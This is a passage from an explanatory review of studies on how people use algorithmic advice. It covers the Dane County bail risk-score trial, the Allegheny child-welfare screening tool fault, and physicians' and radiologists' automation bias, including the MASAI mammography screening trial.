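The same researchers have registered two further studies that address some of these gaps. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes a plan for about 1,500 teachers to grade several exercises with no AI, with an AI grade, or with an AI grade and a short explanation. Some of the AI grades would be correct and others wrong, so the study could measure whether teachers can tell them apart. *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos,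 2026) describes a plan for a teacher training trial with repeated surveys over an eight-week programme and AI grades of varying strictness. The repeated surveys would show whether teachers' reliance on AI grades changes over that time, though the exercises would still be invented and no real student would be waiting for a grade.

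## A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, and Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab tested a risk score in bail hearings. They gave the court the score in a random half of eligible hearings and withheld it in the rest. Imai, Jiang and colleagues published an early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), and believe this was the first real-world randomised trial of how such scores affect judges' decisions.

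The officials were doing their ordinary jobs, and their decisions could keep people in jail, so the trial has the ecological validity that the experiments with recruiters and teachers lacked. Its ground truth is weaker, however, because nobody knows how each defendant would have behaved under a different decision.

### What the score predicts and what the court decides

Dane County calls the officials who hold these hearings Commissioners, though most of the analyses call them judges. A local rule requires a hearing within 48 hours of arrest, according to the interim report by Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*. The Commissioner chooses between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before release. Some defendants pay the bail and go home,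 while others get a signature bond but stay in jail because, for example, immigration authorities want them held. The Commissioner can also impose conditions such as regular check-ins or drug tests.

The score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), rates the risk that a defendant released before trial will miss a court date and the risk that they will be arrested for a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of arrest for a violent crime. Its nine inputs cover the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. Each county adapts a second formula to its own laws and priorities. This formula turns the scores into a recommendation on bail and supervision, which the Commissioner is free to ignore.

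This tool is much simpler than what most people now mean by AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, that the tool's developers apparently used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and rounded the weights to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

The Commissioner also has information that the score leaves out. A police officer's sworn statement describes the incident, and the lawyers may add details about the defendant's job, family or past. A Commissioner who departs from the recommendation may therefore have a good reason.

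The researchers randomised by case number. A court clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and staff printed the score and recommendation for the hearing only if the last digit was even. Only the clerk knew which number was next, so a prosecutor couldn't influence which group a case went into.

### How far the decisions moved

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the early part of the trial. Court staff had calculated the recommendation for every case, including those where the Commissioner never saw it.

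| Commissioner's decision | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, as recommended | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail, as recommended | 149 | 173 |
| Signature bond, against the recommendation | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail, against the recommendation | 89 | 70 |
| All decisions against the recommendation | 284 (30.1%) | 232 (24.5%) |

The hidden recommendations provide a baseline that an ordinary audit of overrides lacks. Commissioners made the recommended decision 70% of the time without seeing the recommendation. Showing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect probably lies between about 2 and 10 points. At 5.6 points, the score changed roughly one decision in 18, after subtracting any changes in the opposite direction. An auditor who saw only the right-hand column might conclude that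 the court followed the score three times out of four, because that column includes decisions that would have matched the recommendation anyway.

About 25% of defendants in each group got cash bail, so the court did not become harsher or more lenient overall. The score mainly affected which defendants got it.

### The outcomes nobody can observe

More agreement with the recommendations is an improvement only if they were better than the decisions they replaced. To find out, the researchers had to count two kinds of error. A missed risk is a signature bond for somebody who is then arrested for a new crime. Needless bail is cash bail for somebody who would not have been arrested for a new crime without it.

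Court records show the missed risks but not the needless bail, because nobody can observe how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved with a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes, or labels, researchers see. Researchers can't infer the missing outcomes from defendants who got signature bonds, because the Commissioner chose those people partly for reasons that aren't on record.

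Randomisation shows whether the score changed the number of defendants who got needless bail, but not what that number was. The counts below come from Imai and colleagues' early analysis, and the team later revised the data slightly.

| Observed result | Score hidden | Score shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 of 943 (22.4%) | 202 of 948 (21.3%) | −1.1 points |
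| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 of 943 (52.4%) | 503 of 948 (53.1%) | +0.7 points |

A defendant is called harmless here if they would not be arrested for a new crime after getting a signature bond, and h is the share of all defendants who are harmless. Nobody knows h, but it should be the same in both groups, apart from chance, because the last digit of the case number decided which group a defendant was in.

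Every harmless defendant gets either a signature bond or needless bail. Therefore

needless bail = h − harmless defendants given a signature bond

That makes h − 52.4% without the score and h − 53.1% with it. Subtracting one from the other gives

(h − 53.1%) − (h − 52.4%) = −0.7 points

The unknown h cancels. If 70% of defendants were harmless, needless bail fell from 17.6% of cases to 16.9%. If 65% were harmless, it fell from 12.6% to 11.9%. The change is the same either way. (The 2025 journal article prints this step with a sign reversed, but the earlier version, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, has it right.)

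Missed risks fell by 1.1 points and needless bail by 0.7, so the total error rate fell by about 1.7 points, calculated from the unrounded figures. Someone who thinks a missed risk is worse than needless bail can give it more weight before adding the two.

A change this small could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95% confidence interval from a 9-point drop in errors to a 5.5-point rise. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the revised data, adjusted for defendants' characteristics, and also found no significant change in errors about new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates. Nor did they find clear evidence that Commissioners were overriding the right recommendations. These results rule out a dramatic improvement, but not a change of a few points in either direction.

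The cancellation also assumes that the score affects the defendant's behaviour only through the bail decision. Otherwise, h could differ between the groups. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that defendants don't know whether the court has the score, but in practice some did. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a hearing where, in front of the defendant, the official called the case "a close call", ordered a signature bond and told the court that this followed the assessment.

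Hearing about a score probably doesn't change many defendants' conduct. Supervision is a more serious concern, because the recommendation also covered supervision and the analysis looks only at bail. MDRC (2023), a research organisation that studied the county's pretrial services, reports that caseworkers also received the scores in the randomised cases. If caseworkers supervised some defendants more closely because of the scores, the scores could have affected behaviour without changing the bail decision.

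### The score and a language model acting alone

No group in the trial left the decision to the score. Researchers can still compare the score with the Commissioner, but only within limits.

When the score and the Commissioner agree, both are right or both are wrong. When the recommendation was cash bail and the Commissioner gave a signature bond, the records show which was right. But in 89 cases (9.4%), the recommendation was a signature bond and the Commissioner, without seeing it, set cash bail. The records don't show how many of these defendants would have committed a new crime if released on a signature bond. The number could be anywhere from none, which would make the score right every time, to all 89, which would make the Commissioner right every time. The data therefore give a range for the difference in error rates instead of a single figure. The other group helps narrow this range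 because its defendants are comparable and only 7.4% of its cases were of this kind.

Despite this uncertainty, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score alone would have produced substantially more needless bail than the Commissioners did. Missed risks generally did not differ significantly between the two. For violent crime, the score's total error rate was significantly higher.

The researchers then gave Llama 3, an open-weight language model from Meta, the same inputs as the score and asked it to decide as a Dane County judge. It too set more needless bail than the Commissioners, and it had a higher total error rate. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because the model dates from 2024 and the researchers used only one prompt and didn't show it the police statement or the lawyers' arguments.

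The comparison with the score is also weaker evidence about judgement than it seems. Only about 5% of defendants were arrested for a violent crime. If avoiding violent crime is the only aim, a court that never set cash bail would be wrong about roughly 5% of defendants, while one that set it for a quarter of them would be wrong about at least 20%. The score recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, compared with 25% for the Commissioners, so it was almost bound to be wrong more often. In signal detection terms, the score had a lower threshold for suspicion, which doesn't show that it was worse at telling dangerous defendants from harmless ones.

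The ranking also depends on how much weight each error gets. For missed court dates, the Commissioners did clearly better than the score only if needless bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed risk. For violent crime, the threshold was only 0.35. Below these thresholds it was unclear which did better, and the score did not do clearly better at any weight the researchers tried.

### The final results

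The 1,891 cases are about 40% of those in the trial, and the researchers had followed them for only one of the planned two years. Ben-Michael and colleagues present their findings as an illustration of the method. Their article appeared after the trial's final report, but the report takes precedence on the effects of the score because it covers the full 30 months with two years of follow-up. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises that report.

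The results confirm that the score moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants rated 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the Commissioner had the score, compared with 58% without it. Most of the difference was offset by more defendants getting bail of $500 or less.

But the score had no clear effect on later outcomes. Of the defendants whose Commissioner had it, 28% were arrested for a new crime, compared with 27% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers also found no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. The summary doesn't give error rates for decisions, so the finding about those still comes from the interim cases.

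Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, and stress that neither is certain. The score may not have predicted behaviour well in Dane County, where defendants with high and low scores missed court dates at surprisingly similar rates. Requiring cash bail instead of a signature bond may also have made little difference to what defendants did. The researchers estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, who would misbehave after a signature bond but not after cash bail.

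If that estimate is right, the trial had little chance of detecting an effect on crime. Suppose the score changed 5.6% of decisions, as in the interim data, and bail would deter 5% of the defendants in those cases. Even if every change was for the better, the score would alter the outcome in only about 0.3% of all cases. The lack of an effect on crime is therefore weak evidence of how well the Commissioners used the advice. Researchers who want to judge oversight by its outcomes need to study decisions that can affect those outcomes.

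The county ended randomisation four years before its justice council heard the final results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, so no new cases would join the comparison group.

### How the result compares with other courts

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. The Dane County trial fits this pattern. They also warn against treating three questions as one: whether a score predicts behaviour, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better with it. A score can do well on one and fail on another. For example, an accurate score does not improve decisions if judges ignore it. The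 reviewers did not search the literature systematically, and most of the studies they found come from the United States.

Their figures also suggest that Dane County's score isn't unusually weak. An earlier review they cite found that six bail risk tools, including this one, had an area under the curve of 0.64 to 0.73. This is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who misbehaves has a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With values in this range, even a judge who used the score perfectly would often be wrong. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the range corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5 to 0.9, compared with 2.1 for Overseer A in the first section.

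The closest comparison is a second trial by largely the same team, in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests there. Utah judges decided from paper files, without a hearing or any argument from lawyers. The score recommended release without cash bail in about two thirds of cases, much as in Dane County. Dane County's Commissioners granted such release to three quarters of defendants, but Utah judges who didn't see the score granted it to only 18%.

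| | Dane County, interim data | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions against the recommendation, score hidden | 30.1% | 57.7% |
| Decisions against the recommendation, score shown | 24.5% | 51.7% |
| Released without cash bail, score hidden | 74.8% | 18.3% |
| Released without cash bail, score shown | 74.4% | 23.6% |

The score raised judges' agreement with its recommendations by about 6 points in both places, but it made the Utah court more lenient and left the overall use of cash bail in Dane County unchanged. To predict what a score will do, a court would first need to know how its own decisions compare with the recommendations, which it can easily find out by calculating the score for past cases. The similar size of the two shifts may also be a coincidence. Utah judges disagreed with the recommendations far more often before they saw the score, and it removed about a tenth of those disagreements,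 compared with almost a fifth in Dane County.

*Triage Score* also questions what counts as a correct decision. The Dane County analysis counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a new crime after a signature bond, even if they would also do so after paying bail. If bail deters only 5% of defendants, most of the cash bail counted as correct prevented no crime. Imai, Shin and colleagues therefore consider what each defendant would do under both decisions. This requires the stronger assumption that the researchers know everything relevant that the judge knew, which is more plausible in Utah, where the researchers had the paper files. By this method, whether judges did better with the score depends on values. The more harm one thinks cash bail itself does, the stronger the case for showing judges the score.

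### How many judges the trial tested

It isn't clear how many people made the decisions in Dane County. Ben-Michael and colleagues refer to "the judge", and Danser and colleagues to "Commissioners", without giving a number. The number matters for transfer because the researchers randomised cases, not officials. The margins of error show how much the results might vary if the same officials heard different cases, but not how other officials would respond. If two Commissioners heard all 1,891 cases, the trial would provide plenty of evidence about those two but very little about judges in general.

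*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate several judges who respond to the score to different degrees, and examines how the estimated average effect changes when different judges hear the cases. A new trial could measure this variation directly by including many judges and reporting the effect for each one.

The same officials also worked with and without the score, sometimes on the same day. They may have learned what kind of defendant gets a high score and used that knowledge when they didn't have one, which would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the score's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that one case doesn't influence another in this way, and they leave out repeat arrests to make the assumption more plausible. Repeat arrests are also difficult to analyse because a defendant returns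 to the study only after another arrest, and the earlier bail decision may have affected the chance of that arrest. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) addresses this problem with data from the same trial. A trial that randomised judges instead of cases would avoid much of the learning problem, but it would need far more judges than one county employs.

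## A software fault in a child-welfare hotline

A software fault at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, sometimes showed staff the wrong risk score. The Wisconsin researchers could withhold a score from a court, but they could hardly have given it a false one deliberately. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the hotline staff, later comparing the displayed scores with the ones the staff should have seen.

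This is a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researchers' control changes conditions for some cases but not others. The researchers compare the cases using records the organisation keeps anyway. The hotline staff were deciding about real children, so planting errors in their work would have been unethical. The drawback is that the wrong scores were not assigned at random.

### How the hotline uses the score

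The law requires the county, which includes Pittsburgh, to investigate some reports, such as those of sexual abuse. For most others, typically about neglect, call workers decide whether to send the report for investigation. They know what the caller said and can look the family up in a county database that includes earlier welfare cases, criminal records and behavioural health records.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in use since August 2016, condenses these data into a score from 1 to 20. Its first version used two models, one to predict whether a child would be placed outside the home and the other to predict whether the hotline would get another call about the child. The worker saw only the highest score for any child in the family.

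If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool flagged the report as a "mandatory screen-in". A worker could still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval, so high scores were harder to override than low ones.

### What the workers did with wrong scores

The fault was in the live database queries, which wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs. The model could therefore treat a parent with several earlier cases as having none.

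De-Arteaga and colleagues examined decisions up to December 2017. They excluded reports without a score, reports that the county had to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation. The remaining 11,802 reports contained 27,575 records, one for each child on a report.

Workers sent 66% of all flagged cases for investigation, but only 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake. So they overrode 43% of the wrong flags and about 34% of the right ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.25, far below Overseer A's 2.1 in the first section.

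Workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent on almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Among cases that should have had a flag, they sent on roughly the same share whatever score the screen displayed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

The investigators' findings support these decisions. Among investigated families in the same 11-to-15 band, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators don't see the score, so it can't have influenced them directly. But, as with bail, the outcome is missing for every family the workers chose not to send for investigation (the selective labels problem).

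The workers had also paid attention to the tool. They sent on about 45% of cases both before and after its launch, but chose different ones. Among cases that the correct score would have flagged, the share they sent on rose from 58% to 71%.

### What they could see that the tool could not

Workers still had the information from the call, and the database still held the correct values for the inputs the tool had read as zeros. Many workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these things helped, but they couldn't test this because their records show what workers decided but not why.

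They also wondered whether people hired after the launch would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the score more closely than senior staff who had worked without it. If that pattern holds, a hotline may lose the people best able to notice a fault as its senior staff leave.

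The tool didn't show its inputs or the reasons for its scores. A worker who had seen "earlier cases: 0" beside a family with a long file might have spotted the fault, or might have believed the zero and not opened the file. Families couldn't help spot it either, because they aren't allowed to know their scores, according to a 2022 Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center.

### How far the fault works as an experiment

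The same three researchers tested their own design in a fuller paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). They counted 10,946 reports after the launch, using slightly different rules for what to include. The displayed score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and correct in 22%.

Most of the errors were small. Some came from changes in the county's information about a family after the call, rather than from the fault. For example, the person recorded as the perpetrator may turn out to be somebody else. The flags show how often an error was large enough to change the procedure.

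| | Flag displayed | Flag not displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score required a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Correct score required no flag | 41 | 8,056 |

The tool failed to flag more than two thirds of the reports it should have flagged, but it wrongly flagged only 41. The headline comparison of 66% with 57% depends on these wrongly flagged reports. If the earlier sample also had about 41, the 57% has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way, so chance could explain the whole difference. The evidence on scores that were too low is much stronger because it rests on thousands of reports.

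The later paper also weakens the claim that workers recognized wrong flags. Workers sent wrongly flagged reports to investigators more often than similar reports without a flag, and investigators less often found a reason to act on them. Neither difference met the researchers' strict threshold for significance, but the researchers see a hint of automation bias. This is compatible with the earlier result, since wrong flags can influence workers, but less than correct ones do.

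The fault did not work like a randomised trial, because its errors were not random among similar families. Fogliato and colleagues trained two models to predict the size of the error from the details of the case, and both did substantially better than guessing. This makes sense, because a false zero changes nothing for a family whose true value is zero.

Another result supports the same conclusion. Among reports with the same correct score, workers were more likely to send on those whose displayed score was too low. A low score is unlikely to have made workers more worried, so these families probably differed in ways that even the correct score did not capture. Consistent with this, investigators opened or reopened cases for these families more often.

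The "correct" score may also be wrong, because the researchers calculated it later from updated records. If an investigation added worrying facts to a family's file, the recalculated score could rise. The original score would then look too low, and the worker who had sent the report on would seem to have noticed an error that did not exist at the time. The researchers expect such updates to matter less than the false zeros.

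It also matters whether workers knew of the fault, since a warning would have made them more suspicious of every score. Indirect evidence suggests they did not know. The county discovered the problem some time after the launch, and the researchers write that workers might have detected it if they had seen the inputs, which implies that they had not detected it. But for the first four months the tool also gave newborns a score of 0 on a scale that starts at 1, so any workers who noticed this had an early reason to distrust the scores.

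Neither the researchers nor the county managed to reproduce the fault. If the researchers had done so, they could have worked out which reports from before the launch it would have affected, and whether workers already treated those reports differently. An organisation that wants to learn from its own faults therefore needs to store what the screen displayed and the inputs behind it.

The study shows that workers did not follow the score blindly, but not that they recognised its errors. A worker who read the file and never looked at the score would also have referred many families with mistakenly low scores for investigation. Decisions changed after the launch, so it is unlikely that most workers ignored the score, but the records don't show whether the worker on any single call recognised an error or never looked at the score.

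Researchers have used accidental errors like this before. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts, where people had miscalculated the recommended sentences. Judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences and to discount those that were too harsh. The hotline workers, by contrast, did more to correct scores that were too low, so the errors people let through seem to depend on the job.

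### Racial disparities

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) analyzed four years of records from the same hotline in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They calculated that the tool alone would have referred Black children's cases for investigation at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children's. The gap in the workers' actual decisions was 9 points. The county then supplied corrected data, and the main conclusion held in a reanalysis, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

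Fogliato and colleagues found a similar result, with a gap of 15 points for the tool alone and 9 points for workers using it. The gap had also been 9 points before workers had the tool, so they kept the tool from widening the gap but did not narrow it.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the tool was not designed to work without people, so the tool-alone comparison is purely theoretical. They compared 79,725 reports from before and after the launch, up to September 2019, and found that the tool reduced the original 10.9-point gap by 3.3 points. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool, which they disclose in the paper.

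Most of the improvement came from reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6 points. These are largely the reports that the tool flags, and Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute the improvement to the flag leaving less room for individual bias. Differences between workers also shrank. Fogliato and colleagues' estimate for flagged cases is in the same direction but is too imprecise to confirm the effect. Across all reports, the gap partly widened again in later years.

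So the rule that makes overrides harder may have made decisions fairer, but may also have led workers to accept some wrong flags. Among high-scoring reports, workers missed fewer children who later went into foster care, but also sent on more families from whom no child was removed. In signal detection terms, the flag lowered workers' threshold for suspicion.

A tool without such a flag may work differently. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool elsewhere, found that access to the score reduced racial disparities among low-risk children.

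### What the workers said

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, watched the Allegheny call workers on the job and interviewed them. Workers relied on details of the case that the model didn't capture and on their own beliefs about what it did well or badly. They also felt pressure from the organisation over how they used the model. They were often judging whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicts what will happen over the next two years.

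A worker who overrides the tool may therefore still think its score is accurate. The worker may agree that a flagged family's long-term risk is high but see no reason for a visit this week, and the records count that decision as disagreement with the tool.

The interviews also suggest how workers could narrow the gap between Black and white children without intending to. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers responded to the score differently depending on a child's race, and concluded that other information explained the result. That information might include how old a family's records are. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by members of Cheng's team, quotes a worker who thought a prison term from ten years ago had no bearing on a family's current situation. If Black families have more old entries of this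 kind in county databases, ignoring those entries would narrow the gap.

Transcripts of caseworkers' discussions fit this account. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, reports that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked context. The Allegheny records show a similar pattern, in that the clearest changes after the launch were at the top of the scale.

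But the records also limit what the interviews can explain. The fault mostly erased family history from the score, and workers still sent on many of the affected families. If they had dismissed history as readily as the remark about prison suggests, the missing entries should have mattered little to them. Perhaps they discounted only old entries, or the calls themselves were alarming. The interviews can't settle this because they took place years after the fault, when the county had replaced the model.

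### The tool since then

The fault data are nine to ten years old and come from the tool's first version. The county replaced that model in late 2018 and updated the tool again in 2019. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, workers now see a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number when a report qualifies for the flag, and they still need a supervisor's approval to leave the report uninvestigated. The county has added a "Low Risk Protocol", which recommends no investigation for low-scoring families without young children. Workers can override that recommendation without special approval.

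In October 2026, the county's page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described the tool as in use. It defines the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". A county report, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), specifies that the score estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home in that time. Because officials decide on removals, even a faultless score partly predicts their decisions, not just what will happen to the child.

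## Doctors in the test room and in the clinic

In medicine, researchers often have a firmer ground truth than in bail or child welfare. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, and two more years of records can show that a woman was healthy. Hospitals also keep their scans and the doctors' original decisions, so researchers can show radiologists the same images in a test and see whether they make the same decisions they made at work.

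### A heart-sound system that breaks down

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated an AI system that gradually failed. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the system's help. Participants read that the system had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but the researchers had edited its answers by hand to make it less reliable with each block of ten recordings. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

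| Recordings | Correct answers from the system | Accuracy of physicians using it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81.5% |
| 11–20 | 60% | above 60%, but below unaided accuracy |
| 21–30 | 50% | above 50%, but below unaided accuracy |
| 31–40 | 0% | 58.3%, also below unaided accuracy |

The article's text gives exact averages for the first and last blocks and shows the middle two only in a graph. Half of the participants classified each sound on their own before they saw the system's answer. Their unaided accuracy didn't change significantly across the blocks, so tiredness or harder recordings are unlikely to explain the decline.

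When the system worked well, the physicians using it did worse than the system alone. After it deteriorated, they did worse with it than without it. Synergy would require the physicians and the system together to outperform each of them alone, and this did not happen in any block.

In the last block every answer from the system was wrong, so the physicians' 58% accuracy there means they caught 58% of the wrong answers and accepted the other 42%. They also rejected correct answers. In the first block the system gave only one wrong answer, but the physicians made almost two mistakes each on average, so they must have rejected at least 9% of its correct answers.

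Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes. Average trust fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. The Allegheny hotline records did not show whether workers had recognised the fault or had simply used other information. Here the researchers could ask, and it seems people can correct some of a faulty system's outputs without realising that it is faulty. That helps individual patients, but nobody reports the fault. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share the task of detecting faults, since they can track results across many patients.

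The experiment differs from a clinic in several ways. Half of the sounds were abnormal, nobody examined a patient, and the system went from good to useless within 40 recordings. A real fault might be harder to notice. The researchers also can't say how much of the last block's result came from the wrong answers and how much from the mismatched pictures.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

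A popular remedy for automation bias is to have people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. The idea is that someone who has already weighed the evidence will treat the AI's answer as a second opinion instead of a starting point.

Schlicker and colleagues expected the physicians who judged first to catch more wrong answers, but they didn't. In the last block, the physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the system's answer first. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups. The gap in the last block is less certain, since a rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% confidence interval from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. So the study doesn't support the remedy, but it doesn't establish that judging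 first does harm.

The physicians who judged first began to doubt themselves before they began to doubt the system, although their own accuracy held up. At the start this was reasonable. Suppose a physician is right three times in four, the system is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the odds that the system is the one in the right are

(0.96 × 0.25) ÷ (0.04 × 0.75) = 8 to 1

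A physician who believes the 96% figure should therefore defer to the AI, even after careful independent thought. Cognitive forcing can't help, because the problem is a false belief about the system, not a lack of effort. The physician would have to infer from the growing number of disagreements that the 96% figure no longer holds. That may be difficult even for experts. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

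Radiology residents gave similar reasons in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026). They rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and could revise their rating after seeing an AI's. When they changed the category, it was sometimes because the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they felt, trust in the AI was the main reason. Cognitive forcing should encourage a second look at the image, but the residents' reasons for their changes are self-reported.

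Schlicker and colleagues think judging first could still help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, but would take more time per patient.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether doctors catch errors in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

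| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist who gives the wrong rating despite a correct suggestion has rejected good advice, which counts as a false alarm. The false-alarm rate was between 18% and 20% in all three groups. The hit rate is harder to determine, because a radiologist can reject a wrong category and choose another wrong one. It was at least as high as the figures in the right-hand column. If it equalled those figures, d′ was about 0.8 for the very experienced radiologists and zero for the inexperienced.

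Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the image was. The Greek teachers likewise deferred to the AI when it was harsh. An obvious explanation for the radiologists' behavior is that missing a cancer usually seems worse than ordering an unnecessary test.

The gap between the two columns doesn't show how much damage the wrong suggestions did, because correct suggestions may also have helped. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), had nine readers examine the same brain scans with and without AI. The AI marked an aneurysm on some scans that had none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced ones stayed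 at 19.

Experience seems to protect people in both imaging studies, though only partly in mammography. It made no difference with heart sounds, where few participants had used digital recordings before. Perhaps experience with the particular task helps, rather than years in medicine, but none of these studies is large enough to show that.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice. The AI was simulated, and 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong, which is a high proportion. The more often the AI is wrong, the more the radiologists' low accuracy on those cases reduces their overall accuracy. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, inexperienced radiologists would rate 62% of mammograms correctly when 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and 77% when 5% were.

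### The Swedish screening trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI in actual breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. It also marked suspicious areas for them.

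The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cancers compared with 93.

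This is a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers narrowly met their goal of showing that screening with AI was not more than 20% worse. They did not show that it was better, because the data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The medical news site ecancer nevertheless reports that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening.

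The other results favour the AI more clearly. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers and ordinary screening found 73.8%, with interval cancers counted as missed. Doctors call this share sensitivity, which is not the same as d′. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), earlier analyses of the trial found that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. The difference in sensitivity still calls for some caution, because sensitivity can also rise if screening detects slow-growing cancers that would not have caused symptoms within two years.

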